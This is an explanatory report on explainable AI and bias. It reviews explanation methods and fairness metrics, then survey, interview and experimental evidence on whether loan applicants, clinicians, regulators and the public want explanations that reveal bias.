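# Do non-experts want explainable AI to reveal bias? What surveys and interviews find, and what developers build

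## What explainable AI is, who it is for, and what bias means

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods and interfaces for telling people how or why an AI system produced an output. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and many are so complex that even their engineers cannot trace how an input led to an output. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to help make decisions about people. One reason researchers and regulators often give for wanting explanations is that an explanation might show whether the system is biased.

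The word "explanation" has to cover a lot, even for a single loan refusal. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an applicant who earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has two recent defaults. A model trained on the records of past borrowers estimates the probability that this person will fail to repay. The estimate is above the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan.

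What people want to know about that refusal depends on their role. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a 2019 IBM Research paper by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, describes these differences. The applicant wants the main reasons and a way to reverse the decision. The loan officer wants to check that the model's recommendation makes sense for this particular person. A regulator wants to know how the system behaves as a whole and whether it complies with the law, while an engineer wants to know where the model is more or less confident, in order to improve it. The applicant in this scenario never asks whether the bank treats people like him worse than others, and only the regulator comes close to asking it.

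In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 100 publications and named fairness as a crucial demand of the people affected by a system's decisions. They distinguish five roles. Developers build the system, deployers choose to bring it into an organisation, and regulators set the rules. A decision-maker, such as a loan officer or recruiter, uses the system's output to decide about someone else. The decision subject is the person being decided about, such as a loan applicant, job seeker or patient. One person can hold two of these roles at once.

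### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as this refusal, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all applicants. European law has not settled which of the two a lender must give. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, including the "logic" of that processing. But *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) shows that lawyers have read similar wording in the EU's data-protection regulation very differently. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's top court, wanted both the general weights and the reasons for the individual result, but an appeal court in Amsterdam asked only for the general weights.

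The style of explanation matters for bias, because a fault can affect a whole model or appear as an odd discrepancy between two cases. In *Explaining Models*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with more than 160 crowdworkers and found that different styles may be better at exposing each kind of fault.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the model's average output and adds or subtracts each input's share to reach that output. For the applicant above, Tajouri and colleagues start at 0.4, add 0.3 for the two defaults and 0.2 for the low income, and subtract 0.1 for the stable job, which gives 0.8. Averaging these shares over many applicants, ignoring plus and minus signs, turns the local explanations into a global ranking. In their example, defaults rank first with 0.55, followed by income with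 0.35 and job with 0.22.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights therefore describe a simplified version of the model, and they hold only for applications similar to this one.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For this loan, it might say that the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had earned at least 1,200 euros a month and had no defaults in the past year. *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) defines the method as a search for the case most similar to the applicant's that gets a different outcome.

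Some of the changes that such a search finds are useless as advice. Górski gives the example of a 55-year-old who learns that the bank would have approved a person of 50 or younger. Nobody can act on that, as they could on advice to cancel a credit card. But the applicant now knows that the model counts age against him, and he can take that to court.

Example-based explanations consist of other cases. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an IBM web demonstration that gives a loan officer a table of earlier customers who resemble the applicant, along with whether they repaid. A method can instead show a typical member of a class, such as a typical refused applicant.

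Rules are if-then statements. Tajouri and colleagues give one for the same loan, in which the score exceeds 0.6 and the bank refuses if income is below 1,000 and there is more than one recent default. The explanation is exact when the model is itself a short list of rules, but approximate when software infers the rules from the behaviour of a more complex model.

The last kind of explanation is general information about the system, such as who is in the training data and how often the model's predictions are correct. This information doesn't explain any particular refusal, but Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counts it as explanation because it helps people understand the model. This broad definition is worth keeping when bias is the concern, because a developer can break down accuracy by sex or age, which isn't possible with the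 reasons for one person's refusal.

### Bias, protected attributes and proxies

Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic distortion, as opposed to random error, which balances out on average. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from this sense in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, but find it too narrow for the risks AI systems pose. In another technical sense, a system needs bias to do its job. A credit model, for example, has to treat reliable and unreliable payers differently. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes this desired bias from the unwanted kind.

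Bias here has the narrower meaning of a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, where someone has reason to object to the difference. The definition includes "serves" because a system can harm people without refusing them anything. For example, a speech recogniser that mishears one accent more than another is also biased in this sense. The definition should be open to dispute, because a bank and a rejected applicant can look at the same gap and disagree about whether anyone has reason to object. People who worry about AI bias also mean quite different things by the word.

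A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or common morality forbids discrimination. Schwartz and colleagues describe two forms of discrimination that US courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means, roughly, that a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others. American regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring either across lending, housing and employment.

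The second form exists largely because of proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected attribute because they are correlated with it. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant living outside one affluent neighbourhood. The software has no data on race, but home address largely substitutes for it because the excluded districts are poorer or more ethnically mixed. Removing race from the data therefore doesn't prevent this kind of bias. Górski points to a similar problem in lending, where research on scoring people by their social networks shows that data that look harmless can carry race or gender into the score.

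A fairness metric measures how a system's results differ between groups or between similar individuals. The simplest ones use only approval rates. If a bank approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women, the difference is 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points, and the ratio is 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75. Equal approval rates, which specialists call demographic parity, would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

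The difference and the ratio can leave different impressions. If the bank approved 4% of men and 2% of women, the difference would be only 2 points, but the ratio would fall to 0.5. Neither figure is enough to show whether the bank has done wrong. Perhaps the women in the example asked for larger loans relative to their income. That might or might not justify the gap, but the bank would at least have to give that explanation.

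### Explaining, measuring and justifying

Explaining a decision, justifying it and measuring a system's fairness are separate tasks that need different information, but a lot of writing about explainable AI doesn't distinguish between them.

An explanation describes how the decision came about. The applicant with two defaults can receive a completely accurate one, with 0.3 for the defaults and 0.2 for the income, and still be unable to work out the bank's approval ratio for women and men. For that he would need the results of many other applicants and the group each of them belongs to. A published ratio of 0.75, in turn, doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular woman.

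Researchers disagree about how far an explanation can replace a measurement. Langer and colleagues are hopeful that explanations can help people find the factors behind an unfair decision. They also distinguish between people's ability to tell whether a system is fair and whether it is in fact fair. Explanations mainly help people judge a system's fairness, and someone then has to change the system if it is unfair.

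Some researchers doubt that explanations can reliably show whether a model is fair. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021), a workshop paper, warns that explanation algorithms can ignore or obscure the properties that make a model fair or unfair. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, no method that explains a finished model from the outside can reliably certify that the model is fair.

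A justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable. In Tajouri and colleagues' loan example, the bank explains that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the instalments. He may well ask who set that level. The bank's justification is that the level follows from regulatory guidelines and from a credit policy meant to keep people out of debts they cannot repay.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people subject to AI decisions want to know why an outcome is right as well as how it came about, and that explainable AI has mostly dealt with the "how". Górski makes a legal version of this argument. He observes that nobody expects a judge to hand over a record of firing neurons, and that a lender who hands over model weights is doing something similar.

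However, a justification can hide the real reason for a decision. The company that filters by address could say that it hires nearby residents to support the local economy, which might sound public-spirited. An applicant who suspects bias would still do well to ask for the rejection rates.

### Who counts as a non-expert, and what is in question

In this report, a non-expert is a person without training in machine learning. Jin and colleagues use a similar definition, based on technical knowledge of AI, data science or programming. Non-experts therefore include most loan applicants, as well as the doctor who reads a diagnostic system's output every day and the recruiter who works from a ranked list of candidates, however much they know about medicine or hiring. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues also group subject-matter experts with lay users in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023),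 a study of 12 art historians trying out an image-search tool.

A surgeon and a first-time borrower can be grouped together because neither can examine the model's inner workings, so both depend on whatever explanation someone else has decided to show them. They still differ in important ways, since the surgeon can tell when a system relies on a medically absurd feature, and she sees many cases, while the borrower sees only his own.

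That dependence matters more because there is little good evidence about what such people want. The belief that explanations serve fairness is widespread in official documents. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. But of the 34 publications that Langer and colleagues list as linking explanations to fairness, 31 do not investigate the link empirically. When a paper did not make clear which group held a demand, Langer and colleagues assigned it to one themselves, mostly by common sense. So the claim that affected people want fairness from explainable AI may rest on a researcher's reasonable guess.

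Non-experts may also not receive the relevant information. Tajouri and colleagues wrote sample explanations of a loan refusal for different audiences. The lay applicant learns that another 100 euros of monthly income would have secured the loan. Only the version for developers includes the remark that the model's error rate remains high for applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. A young applicant might have used that remark to allege bias. These examples are invented and are not evidence of what banks do.

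Kolářová and Schmude argue that institutions should be responsible for checking automated decisions, because individual complaints cannot fix a systemic fault. But they also want a person to be able to trigger a review when, for example, a decision looks racially biased although the organisation claims to use a race-neutral algorithm. To do that, the person must care enough to look for a problem and notice signs of one. Whether non-experts want explanations in order to find bias, and whether the explanations they get let them find it, are empirical questions.

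## Which groups want explanations that reveal bias

Some researchers have asked people what they want explanations for. Others have inferred it from published papers, which shows what the field believes people want but is weak evidence that the belief is true. Finding bias is one of the reasons reported in both kinds of work, though it doesn't seem to be the main one for most groups.

Brennen (2020), in *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"*, reported on nine months of research with 60 stakeholders, conducted through 40 interviews and two focus groups. Brennen identified three purposes for explanations: debugging a model, understanding bias and building trust. Brennen thinks each purpose belongs to a different sort of user and will probably need a different kind of explanation, and found that existing tools serve the three unevenly. This is decent evidence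 that some people want to understand bias for its own sake. We can't tell how many, because the list of purposes would be the same whether five of the 60 had raised bias or fifty.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) read 58 papers about explanation systems or their users and recorded which needs each paper mentioned. They did no new interviews for this count, although some of the papers report interviews. Building trust came up in 26 papers. Debugging or improving a model and justifying a decision to someone else each came up in 21, and complying with rules came up in 17. Only eight papers mentioned detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour.

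That comparison is a little unfair, since trust and debugging are broad aims and detecting bad behaviour is a specific task. The papers rarely named specific tasks, and this one ranked second among the five that Suresh and colleagues counted. The figure of eight is also rough, because it mixes discrimination with ordinary mistakes and includes two papers because they mention finding unknown flaws. But some questions about bias were counted in other categories. Asking whether race influenced an outcome counted as understanding the influence of a factor (11 papers), and challenging a discriminatory decision counted as contesting a decision (seven papers).

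Suresh and colleagues expect almost everyone involved with a model to want to know how biased it may be. They also point out that people look for discrimination to serve a further aim, such as contesting a decision, checking that a company is obeying the law, repairing the model or deciding how far to rely on it. They warn against inferring these aims from a person's role alone, because a lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision about somebody else. Still, what people can do with information about bias depends a good deal on their role.

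### Decision subjects

Langer and colleagues infer from the literature that decision subjects want fairness. They trace this demand to the worry that a patient, job applicant or defendant may lose out because of what other members of their group have done, rather than their own actions. Such a person would want to know how far a protected attribute influenced the decision, presumably so they could contest it.

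Hardly any of this comes from the people affected. Most of the papers Suresh and colleagues found on contesting decisions make legal arguments that people should be able to contest them, and few offer a method or system to help people do so. Langer and colleagues call for more empirical research on which demands matter to whom. But they also suggest that psychologists could refine the list by taking affected people's perspective, which is different from asking them.

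They also say that a job candidate who scores low on a selection test may want to know why, but that a full answer could help later candidates game the test and so make it useless. This gives an employer a legitimate reason to refuse, but a much weaker one when the candidate asks about bias, because knowing the pass rates of men and women doesn't help anyone answer the test questions.

A general survey can reach people whom such decisions may affect. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents, which the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. It asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and respondents could choose several answers. Laws and regulation were chosen by 72%, procedures for appealing against AI decisions by 65%, and information on how an AI system had made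 a decision about them by 61%.

A majority want explanations of decisions about themselves, and a slightly larger majority want a way to appeal, for which an explanation would be useful. Neither answer mentions bias, and an applicant may want to appeal for another reason, such as the system using the wrong income figure.

People also cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, compared with 93% for driverless cars. Benefit claimants who don't ask about bias may therefore simply not know that an AI system was involved in the decision.

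### Decision-makers

Langer and colleagues say that doctors, judges, loan officers and hiring managers mainly want a system to be usable and to know when to trust it. They list fairness as a concern of affected people and regulators, but not of these decision-makers. Suresh and colleagues disagree, citing interview studies with clinicians as evidence that the people who operate a model also want to assess its bias. In one of those studies, doctors consistently wanted to know an AI tool's specific limitations so that they could allow for them. A radiologist who learned that a system misses more tumours in one group of patients could examine those patients' scans more closely.

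Decision-makers also have to answer to other people. Clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments wanted to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and the head of AI at a bank described the same need with customers. This need is in some tension with looking for bias, since someone who has to defend a decision has little reason to look for a fault in it. It is a separate question whether a loan officer would open an explanation that might show a fault.

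For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals because they thought many published lists of who needs which explanations were speculative. They used the interviews to write a "Playbook" for developers on what people in different roles want to understand. All 18 had postgraduate degrees and experience with AI or autonomous systems, and 16 were men. Several had built such systems. Only four described themselves as end-users, and none of the four was mainly an end-user. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to what a typical loan officer wants, let alone a loan applicant.

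The interviews averaged 23 minutes and followed seven prepared questions, including whether participants wanted to know more about how AI systems work so they could use them better. Hoffman and colleagues had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting, but only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Three said they wanted to know how the AI works, while others said they didn't care or didn't need to know.

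Thirteen of the 18 talked about what other people need to understand, and such remarks were more common than statements of their own needs. People seem readier to believe that somebody else needs an explanation than that they do themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask professionals what applicants or patients want.

None of the seven questions mentions bias, but it came up. Participants were more curious about a system's data than about its inner workings. They wanted to know what data it was trained on and whether those data had made it biased. One said, "Need to know whether there is bias, and then what those biases are." They were mostly concerned about reliability, because a system that has learned from the wrong data gives outputs they cannot use. A rejected applicant would have a somewhat different complaint, though some of the same information would help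 with both.

Many participants also wanted to be able to ask a person about the system. They said they had learned more from talking with a developer, or with someone they found through their professional network, than from its explanations. Most applicants and claimants have no such contacts.

### Regulators, managers and developers

Regulators want to know whether a system complies with the law and who is responsible if it doesn't. Langer and colleagues hope that explanations will help trace errors to the people responsible. Suresh and colleagues add that checking compliance may require knowing how a particular factor influences the output, because the rules may limit when an organisation can use it. A company's internal auditors can do similar checks before a system is launched. They may want as much detail about individual cases as engineers do, even if they know far less about machine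 learning.

Regulators can also want explanations on other people's behalf. For example, *Explaining AI in practice*, by the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute, sets out good practice for organisations that have to explain AI decisions to the people affected. The guidance isn't a statutory code, so an applicant cannot enforce it as one.

Managers who bring a system into an organisation have mixed motives. Langer and colleagues say these managers want the system to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination. A manager could use evidence of bias to reject a product or demand changes before the organisation becomes liable. But managers also want their staff to accept the system, and they most fear that people will refuse to use one that works properly. Reassuring explanations serve this second aim, but revealing a bias probably doesn't.

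Suresh and colleagues found papers in which explanations were meant to persuade the user. They left persuasion out of their scheme because it is a goal of the company, not a need of the person reading the explanation. That makes sense in a classification of users' needs, but the company has a large say in which explanations people get, so its wish to persuade them matters a lot in practice.

Developers care about bias partly because they want their models to perform better. If an explanation reveals that some kinds of cases are underrepresented in the training data, they can adjust the training and make the model more accurate. But a developer who looks only for errors would have no reason to change a hiring model that predicts a company's past choices very accurately, even if those choices, and therefore the model, were biased.

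Suresh and colleagues would like more people to take part in debugging. They draw on research holding that people who live or work with a system often notice its errors better than its developers do, since the errors usually have no direct consequences for the developers. On this view, a claimant who knows nothing about machine learning may be the first to notice that a benefits system fails people with irregular work. She would want an explanation in order to improve the system, a goal most authors attribute only to engineers.

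### The general public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One survey covered a representative sample of 5,410 US adults, and the other covered 1,013 AI experts found among authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Respondents rated their concern about several possible problems with AI, from "extremely" to "not at all". In both surveys, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI.

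Among the public, this puts bias roughly level with job losses (56%) and loss of human connection (57%), and behind inaccurate information (66%). Bias stands out more among the experts, because only 25% of them were as concerned about job losses and 37% about loss of human connection. Two-thirds of the experts worked at colleges or universities, so they are not quite a sample of developers.

These figures measure worry about bias, and a worried person may not want an explanation. Some would prefer a human to make the decision, or would leave the problem to the government. In the same survey, about six in ten US adults were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. On another question, 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which could include a right to an explanation but could just as well mean a right to opt out.

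The British survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, asked about explanations directly. It first told respondents that many AI systems are meant to make decisions faster and more accurately than humans can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how the systems reached them. It then offered several statements about this trade-off. 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, with 37% saying humans, not computers, should make these decisions. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation.

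This preference was strong and had changed little in two years, and it varied with age. People under 35 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy, while those aged 55 and over most often wanted humans to make the decisions and be able to explain them. But the introduction to the question was about speed and accuracy, so respondents could choose any of these answers without thinking about bias.

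Another part of the survey makes it possible to compare the two worries. For each of eight uses of AI, respondents saw lists of possible concerns and benefits and could tick as many as they liked. The table shows the share who ticked each of three items for four of these uses.

| Use of AI | Hard to understand how decisions are reached | AI will discriminate | AI will reduce discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
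| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 54% | 14% | 39% |
| Predicting whether someone will repay a loan | 54% | 16% | 44% |
| Predicting cancer risk from a scan | 41% | 21% | 32% |
| Mental-health chatbots | 44% | 12% | 27% |

For welfare benefits, 54% of respondents worried about opacity and 14% about discrimination, so at least 40% worried about opacity but not discrimination. Most people who object to an opaque benefits system must therefore have some reason other than a worry about discrimination. In all four cases, more people expected AI to reduce discrimination than to cause it. Many of them may see biased officials as the problem and AI as a possible remedy.

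The wording probably explains part of this. For loans and welfare, the discrimination item compared the system with people. In the welfare case, the concern was that it would be "more likely than welfare officers to discriminate". Someone who thinks the software and the officers are equally likely to discriminate has no reason to tick that. For large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, half of respondents ticked the concern that the model would "be biased because of the data it is trained on". This item makes no comparison with humans and gives a reason for the bias, so the jump from 14% to 50% can't be attributed to the technology alone.

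### Whether people at greater risk worry more

If people want explanations to protect themselves from unfair treatment, members of groups that are often treated unfairly should want them more than others do. The Ada Lovelace Institute recruited extra respondents from some of these groups. Its sample included 198 Black and 433 Asian people, and more than 1,300 people on low incomes.

Police use of facial recognition concerned 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits concerned 71% of Black respondents, compared with 59% of the public. But the possibility that facial recognition would discriminate more than the police do was not among Black and Asian respondents' three most common concerns about the technology. Like everyone else, they were most often concerned that the police would rely on it too heavily, that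 it would gather personal information that others might obtain, and that it would lead to false accusations.

Black and Asian respondents may still have had bias in mind. More than six in ten of them worried about false accusations, compared with 54% of the public. The report mentions research in which facial recognition classified white men more accurately than darker-skinned women. A Black respondent who fears a false match may well be thinking of this kind of bias, but have chosen the box about innocent people because it described that fear more closely.

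Income was more consistently linked to attitudes than ethnicity was. The institute calculated how far each person thought a technology's benefits outweighed their concerns about it, then compared people similar in age, education, digital skills and other respects. Those on low incomes were still more negative about most of the technologies. Black respondents were also more negative about most of them before this adjustment, but afterwards the difference was no longer statistically significant. The institute suggests that poorer people may fear biased decisions about loans or welfare benefits. This is plausible, but the analysis measured overall attitudes, not the reasons for them.

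The American results are also mixed. White adults were more likely than Black, Hispanic or Asian adults to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. However, McClain and colleagues found that 46% of Black adults said AI designers do a bad job of taking Black people's views into account, compared with 37% of white adults. Nearly equal shares (16% and 17%) said designers do this well, and white adults were more often unsure.

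Similarly, 38% of women thought designers do a bad job of taking women's views into account, compared with 30% of men. But Hispanic and Asian adults were about as critical as white adults of how designers treat their own group, and more of them gave a positive answer. So belonging to a disadvantaged group doesn't reliably make people more suspicious of AI. The differences are clearest when a question is about something the group has particular reason to fear, such as a police camera or a benefits decision.

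## Whether survey answers show a real demand

Some people may tell a researcher that they want to know about bias but never look for it, while others may care about bias without mentioning it, so how researchers ask matters a lot. Prompted demand is what people say they want after the researcher has named bias or put it on a list. Unprompted demand is what they raise themselves. Revealed demand is what their behaviour shows they want, such as which explanations they open, choose or pay for.

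*EUCA* (2021), an interview study of end-users, gave its participants a set of goals for wanting an explanation, including "detect bias". Suppose a woman ticks that goal on a researcher's list. A month later a bank refuses her a loan, and she never presses the "Why?" button on its website. She has shown prompted demand but no revealed demand, and nobody knows whether she would have brought up bias on her own.

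Her tick may have meant nothing, but it may also have been sincere. She may have missed the button, or guessed that it would only give her information about her income. Or she may think that checking for bias is a regulator's job, and have ticked the box because she wants somebody to do it.

Pressing the button would not have shown a demand for finding bias either. A refused applicant who opens the explanation may only want to know how to get the loan next time. Her behaviour would reveal that demand only if it depended on whether the explanation could show bias.

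### The why-not mentality

When researchers ask users whether they would like a particular explanation, users tend to say yes even if they don't need it, because saying yes seems to have no downside. In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to distrust prompted answers. They credit the point to earlier work by Droste and colleagues, who called it the "why-not mentality".

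In real use, explanations do have costs. They can cause stress and add to the user's mental load, and they can reduce trust by revealing flaws in a system that had seemed flawless. (If the flaw is bias, of course, a loss of trust may be exactly what the user needs.)

Researchers can avoid the why-not mentality by asking an open question, such as what the person would have liked the software to explain. But people then have to imagine what they might have wanted, which Deters and colleagues warn introduces a "hypothetical bias". The problem is probably worse for discrimination, because someone who has never heard that a credit model can treat women differently is unlikely to think of asking about it. Open questions may well understate the demand, whereas a list probably overstates it.

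The results of one survey fit the why-not mentality. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) reports high demand for explanations of all 14 systems that respondents saw, some with AI and some without. Respondents with little affinity for technology wanted explanations of ordinary software just as much as of AI. Those with more affinity, especially computer scientists, wanted fewer explanations of ordinary software but about as many explanations of AI as everyone else did.

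The less technical respondents may have said yes to everything, or all software may be opaque to them, which would make their answers sensible. Either way, their requests for an explanation of an AI system are weak evidence that they worry about AI in particular, and weaker evidence that they worry about bias.

In an earlier study, Deters and colleagues tracked which explanations people requested while using software, instead of asking which ones they wanted. The team built the software with an explainer that was available at every point and covered various aspects of the system. Participants experienced the drawbacks of explanations as well as the benefits, so they had a reason to request only the ones they wanted.

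Seeing which explanations users request is a much better test of demand than a list, but it takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write an explanation for every part of the system in advance. Users can also only request what somebody has written, so if none of the explanations compares groups of people to reveal bias, we can't tell from the requests whether users want such a comparison.

Deters and colleagues have since looked for signs that a user needs an explanation that are easier to collect. They asked 66 people about software they had recently used, what they had wanted explained and what they were doing at the time. From the answers, they identified 17 kinds of behaviour, such as entering the wrong password several times, and eight kinds of system event that might signal a need. These signals should work quite well for detecting confusion, but it is hard to see how they would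 detect a need for an explanation of bias. A credit model could mark a woman down for her sex even if she filled in the form perfectly and never saw an error message.

### What non-experts ask when they choose the questions

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Austria who had little or no experience with algorithms or AI. The participants questioned the researcher, reversing the usual roles. Each participant considered one of two systems and had to vote on whether to adopt it, as if in a referendum.

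Twelve of them considered an algorithm that a company had developed for the Austrian employment agency (AMS). It predicted a job-seeker's chances of finding work, and counsellors would have used the score to help decide what support to offer. Its inputs included gender, age group, citizenship, health impairments and, for women only, care obligations. The agency never used it live and put it on hold in 2021 after objections about privacy.

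The other twelve considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls and also collects data on sleep, movement and eating. Bias could be a problem here too, because biased training data can make such devices less accurate for some groups.

Nine of the participants were likely users of the system: six personnel counsellors, two care workers and a doctor. The other 15 were mostly job-seekers and retired people, on whom an organisation might use it.

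Participants had 30 minutes to ask questions, which the researcher answered aloud. For the first 15 minutes, they came up with their own questions. For the second 15, they could also use a shortened version of the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that other researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. One of its questions was "What are the limitations/biases of the data?" The study therefore allows a rare comparison of what the same people ask before and after they see a question about bias.

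The table shows how many questions Schmude and colleagues counted in each category, over both halves of the interview.

| Category | What the questions were about | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| System context | Why and how an organisation would introduce the system, and who is responsible | 69 |
| System usage | How to operate it, what it costs and how it affects people's dealings with each other | 89 |
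| Data | What data the system uses, where they come from and whether they are safe | 43 |
| System specifications | Inputs, abilities, errors, limits and the meaning of technical terms | 187 |

The total of 69 seems to leave out nine questions about whether using the system would be right, since the counts for the topics in that category add up to 78.

The largest figure is the weakest evidence of unprompted demand, because participants asked many of the 187 questions only after seeing the list and copied some of them from it word for word. Most of the questions about data also came after the list. Fourteen questions asked what a machine-learning concept meant, often because the participant had come across a term such as "algorithm", "biases" or "predictions". If a researcher had given these participants a list of purposes to tick, some would presumably have ticked "detect bias" without knowing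 what it meant.

But people can be concerned about bias without knowing the word. Participants asked 31 questions about the system's inputs, 28 of them about the employment algorithm, and most of these came before the list. They wanted to know which characteristics the algorithm considered, how it weighed them and why it included them. When the characteristics include gender and citizenship, asking why one is included can easily be a question about bias.

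One personnel counsellor asked what the input "regional labor market" meant. The researcher explained that it showed how many jobs were available but also stood in for the person's place of residence. The counsellor replied, "I find that quite discriminatory, I have to say." The counsellor had no technical background and had asked only about an unfamiliar term, but recognised the proxy at once. Participants in this group also often mentioned discrimination as a risk.

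These questions about inputs are the study's best evidence that people want to know about bias even when no one prompts them, but we can't tell how many of the 28 had that purpose. A job-seeker who asks how much education counts may be worried about unfairness or deciding whether to take a course.

### Whether questions about intention are questions about bias

Participants asked 18 questions about the intention behind a system and nine about whether using it would be right, together about 7% of all the questions. Only some of these can be read as questions about bias.

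The questions about rightness touched on the unfair distribution of resources, which is close to bias, but other questions were not about bias. One counsellor doubted that anyone could "categorize every human being in such a scientific way", an objection that would apply even if the algorithm treated men and women alike. A participant in the wristband group wondered who would be responsible if a person who often falls were still free to walk around.

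The questions about intention had less to do with bias. One participant asked what benefit society could expect from the employment algorithm, and another asked how the wristband's designers had come up with the idea of tracking location. Schmude and colleagues found that many of these questions concerned the beliefs and values of the institution behind the system. One job-seeker thought the algorithm served the employment agency's interests rather than their own. Equal scores for men and women would not resolve that complaint, because the agency might be treating both badly.

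These questions also depended on how risky the system seemed. Participants who saw high risks asked about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked how the system worked. The wristband group asked 30 questions about operating the device, such as whether it was waterproof, and 30 about what it could do. Eleven of the 12 voted to adopt it. In the employment group, five voted yes, six voted no and one declined to vote. People may therefore ask about bias only if they already distrust a system, so they may not ask about it when a popular device works badly for some of its wearers.

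Silence is also hard to interpret for other reasons. Several participants felt they were missing something important but couldn't say what. Some said they would probably not care about the system even if an organisation used it on them, because they weren't interested or thought their opinion wouldn't count. Others wanted to rely on someone else's judgement, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" The answers made nine participants more confident in their vote, but six felt they understood the system less than before.

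Schmude and colleagues turned the questions into a catalogue for developers, the XAI Novice Question Bank. It adds questions about context and usage to the list from AI professionals. Bias comes under the question of whether the data are "correct / representative / safe" and has no entry of its own. A developer could answer that question by describing the data's quality without saying whether the system's results differ between men and women.

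One limit of the study is that all the participants came from one region and talked to a researcher. Schmude and colleagues expect that participants would have asked different questions if someone else had given the explanations. A more important limit is that no participant had received a decision about themselves. The researchers had also removed questions about individual cases from the list, including why two people might get different predictions. A refused applicant who compared results with a friend would probably ask that question first.

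### Decision-makers who preferred not to know

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment on whether decision-makers would open an explanation that might show bias. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one classed by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could look at the AI's predictions, and many could also choose whether to see an explanation of how the AI had reached them.

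Chan (2025) registered a plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, before running the study. It called for 2,500 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half would have a financial interest in whether the borrower repaid. The explanations would come in three versions. The first would give a vague description of how the AI worked, the second would add SHAP values for the borrower's finances, and the third would also include race and gender.

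Participants had little money at stake. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and the other could earn a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment.

About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Tying their bonus to repayment made people more eager to see the prediction and less eager to see the explanation. Altiorem reports that this increased avoidance of the explanation by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies avoidance rates of about 45% with a fixed bonus and about 54% with a repayment bonus. The gap was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness.

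Participants with money at stake seem to have avoided the explanation because of what they might learn from it about discrimination. Laziness can't easily explain the gap between the two groups, which almost vanished in a version of the experiment where Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The gap also faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

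When the explanation showed that race and gender had added to a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to give the two borrowers equal loans. That is a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 18% to 26%. The explanation changed some decisions, but about three-quarters of the participants who saw it still didn't choose equal loans.

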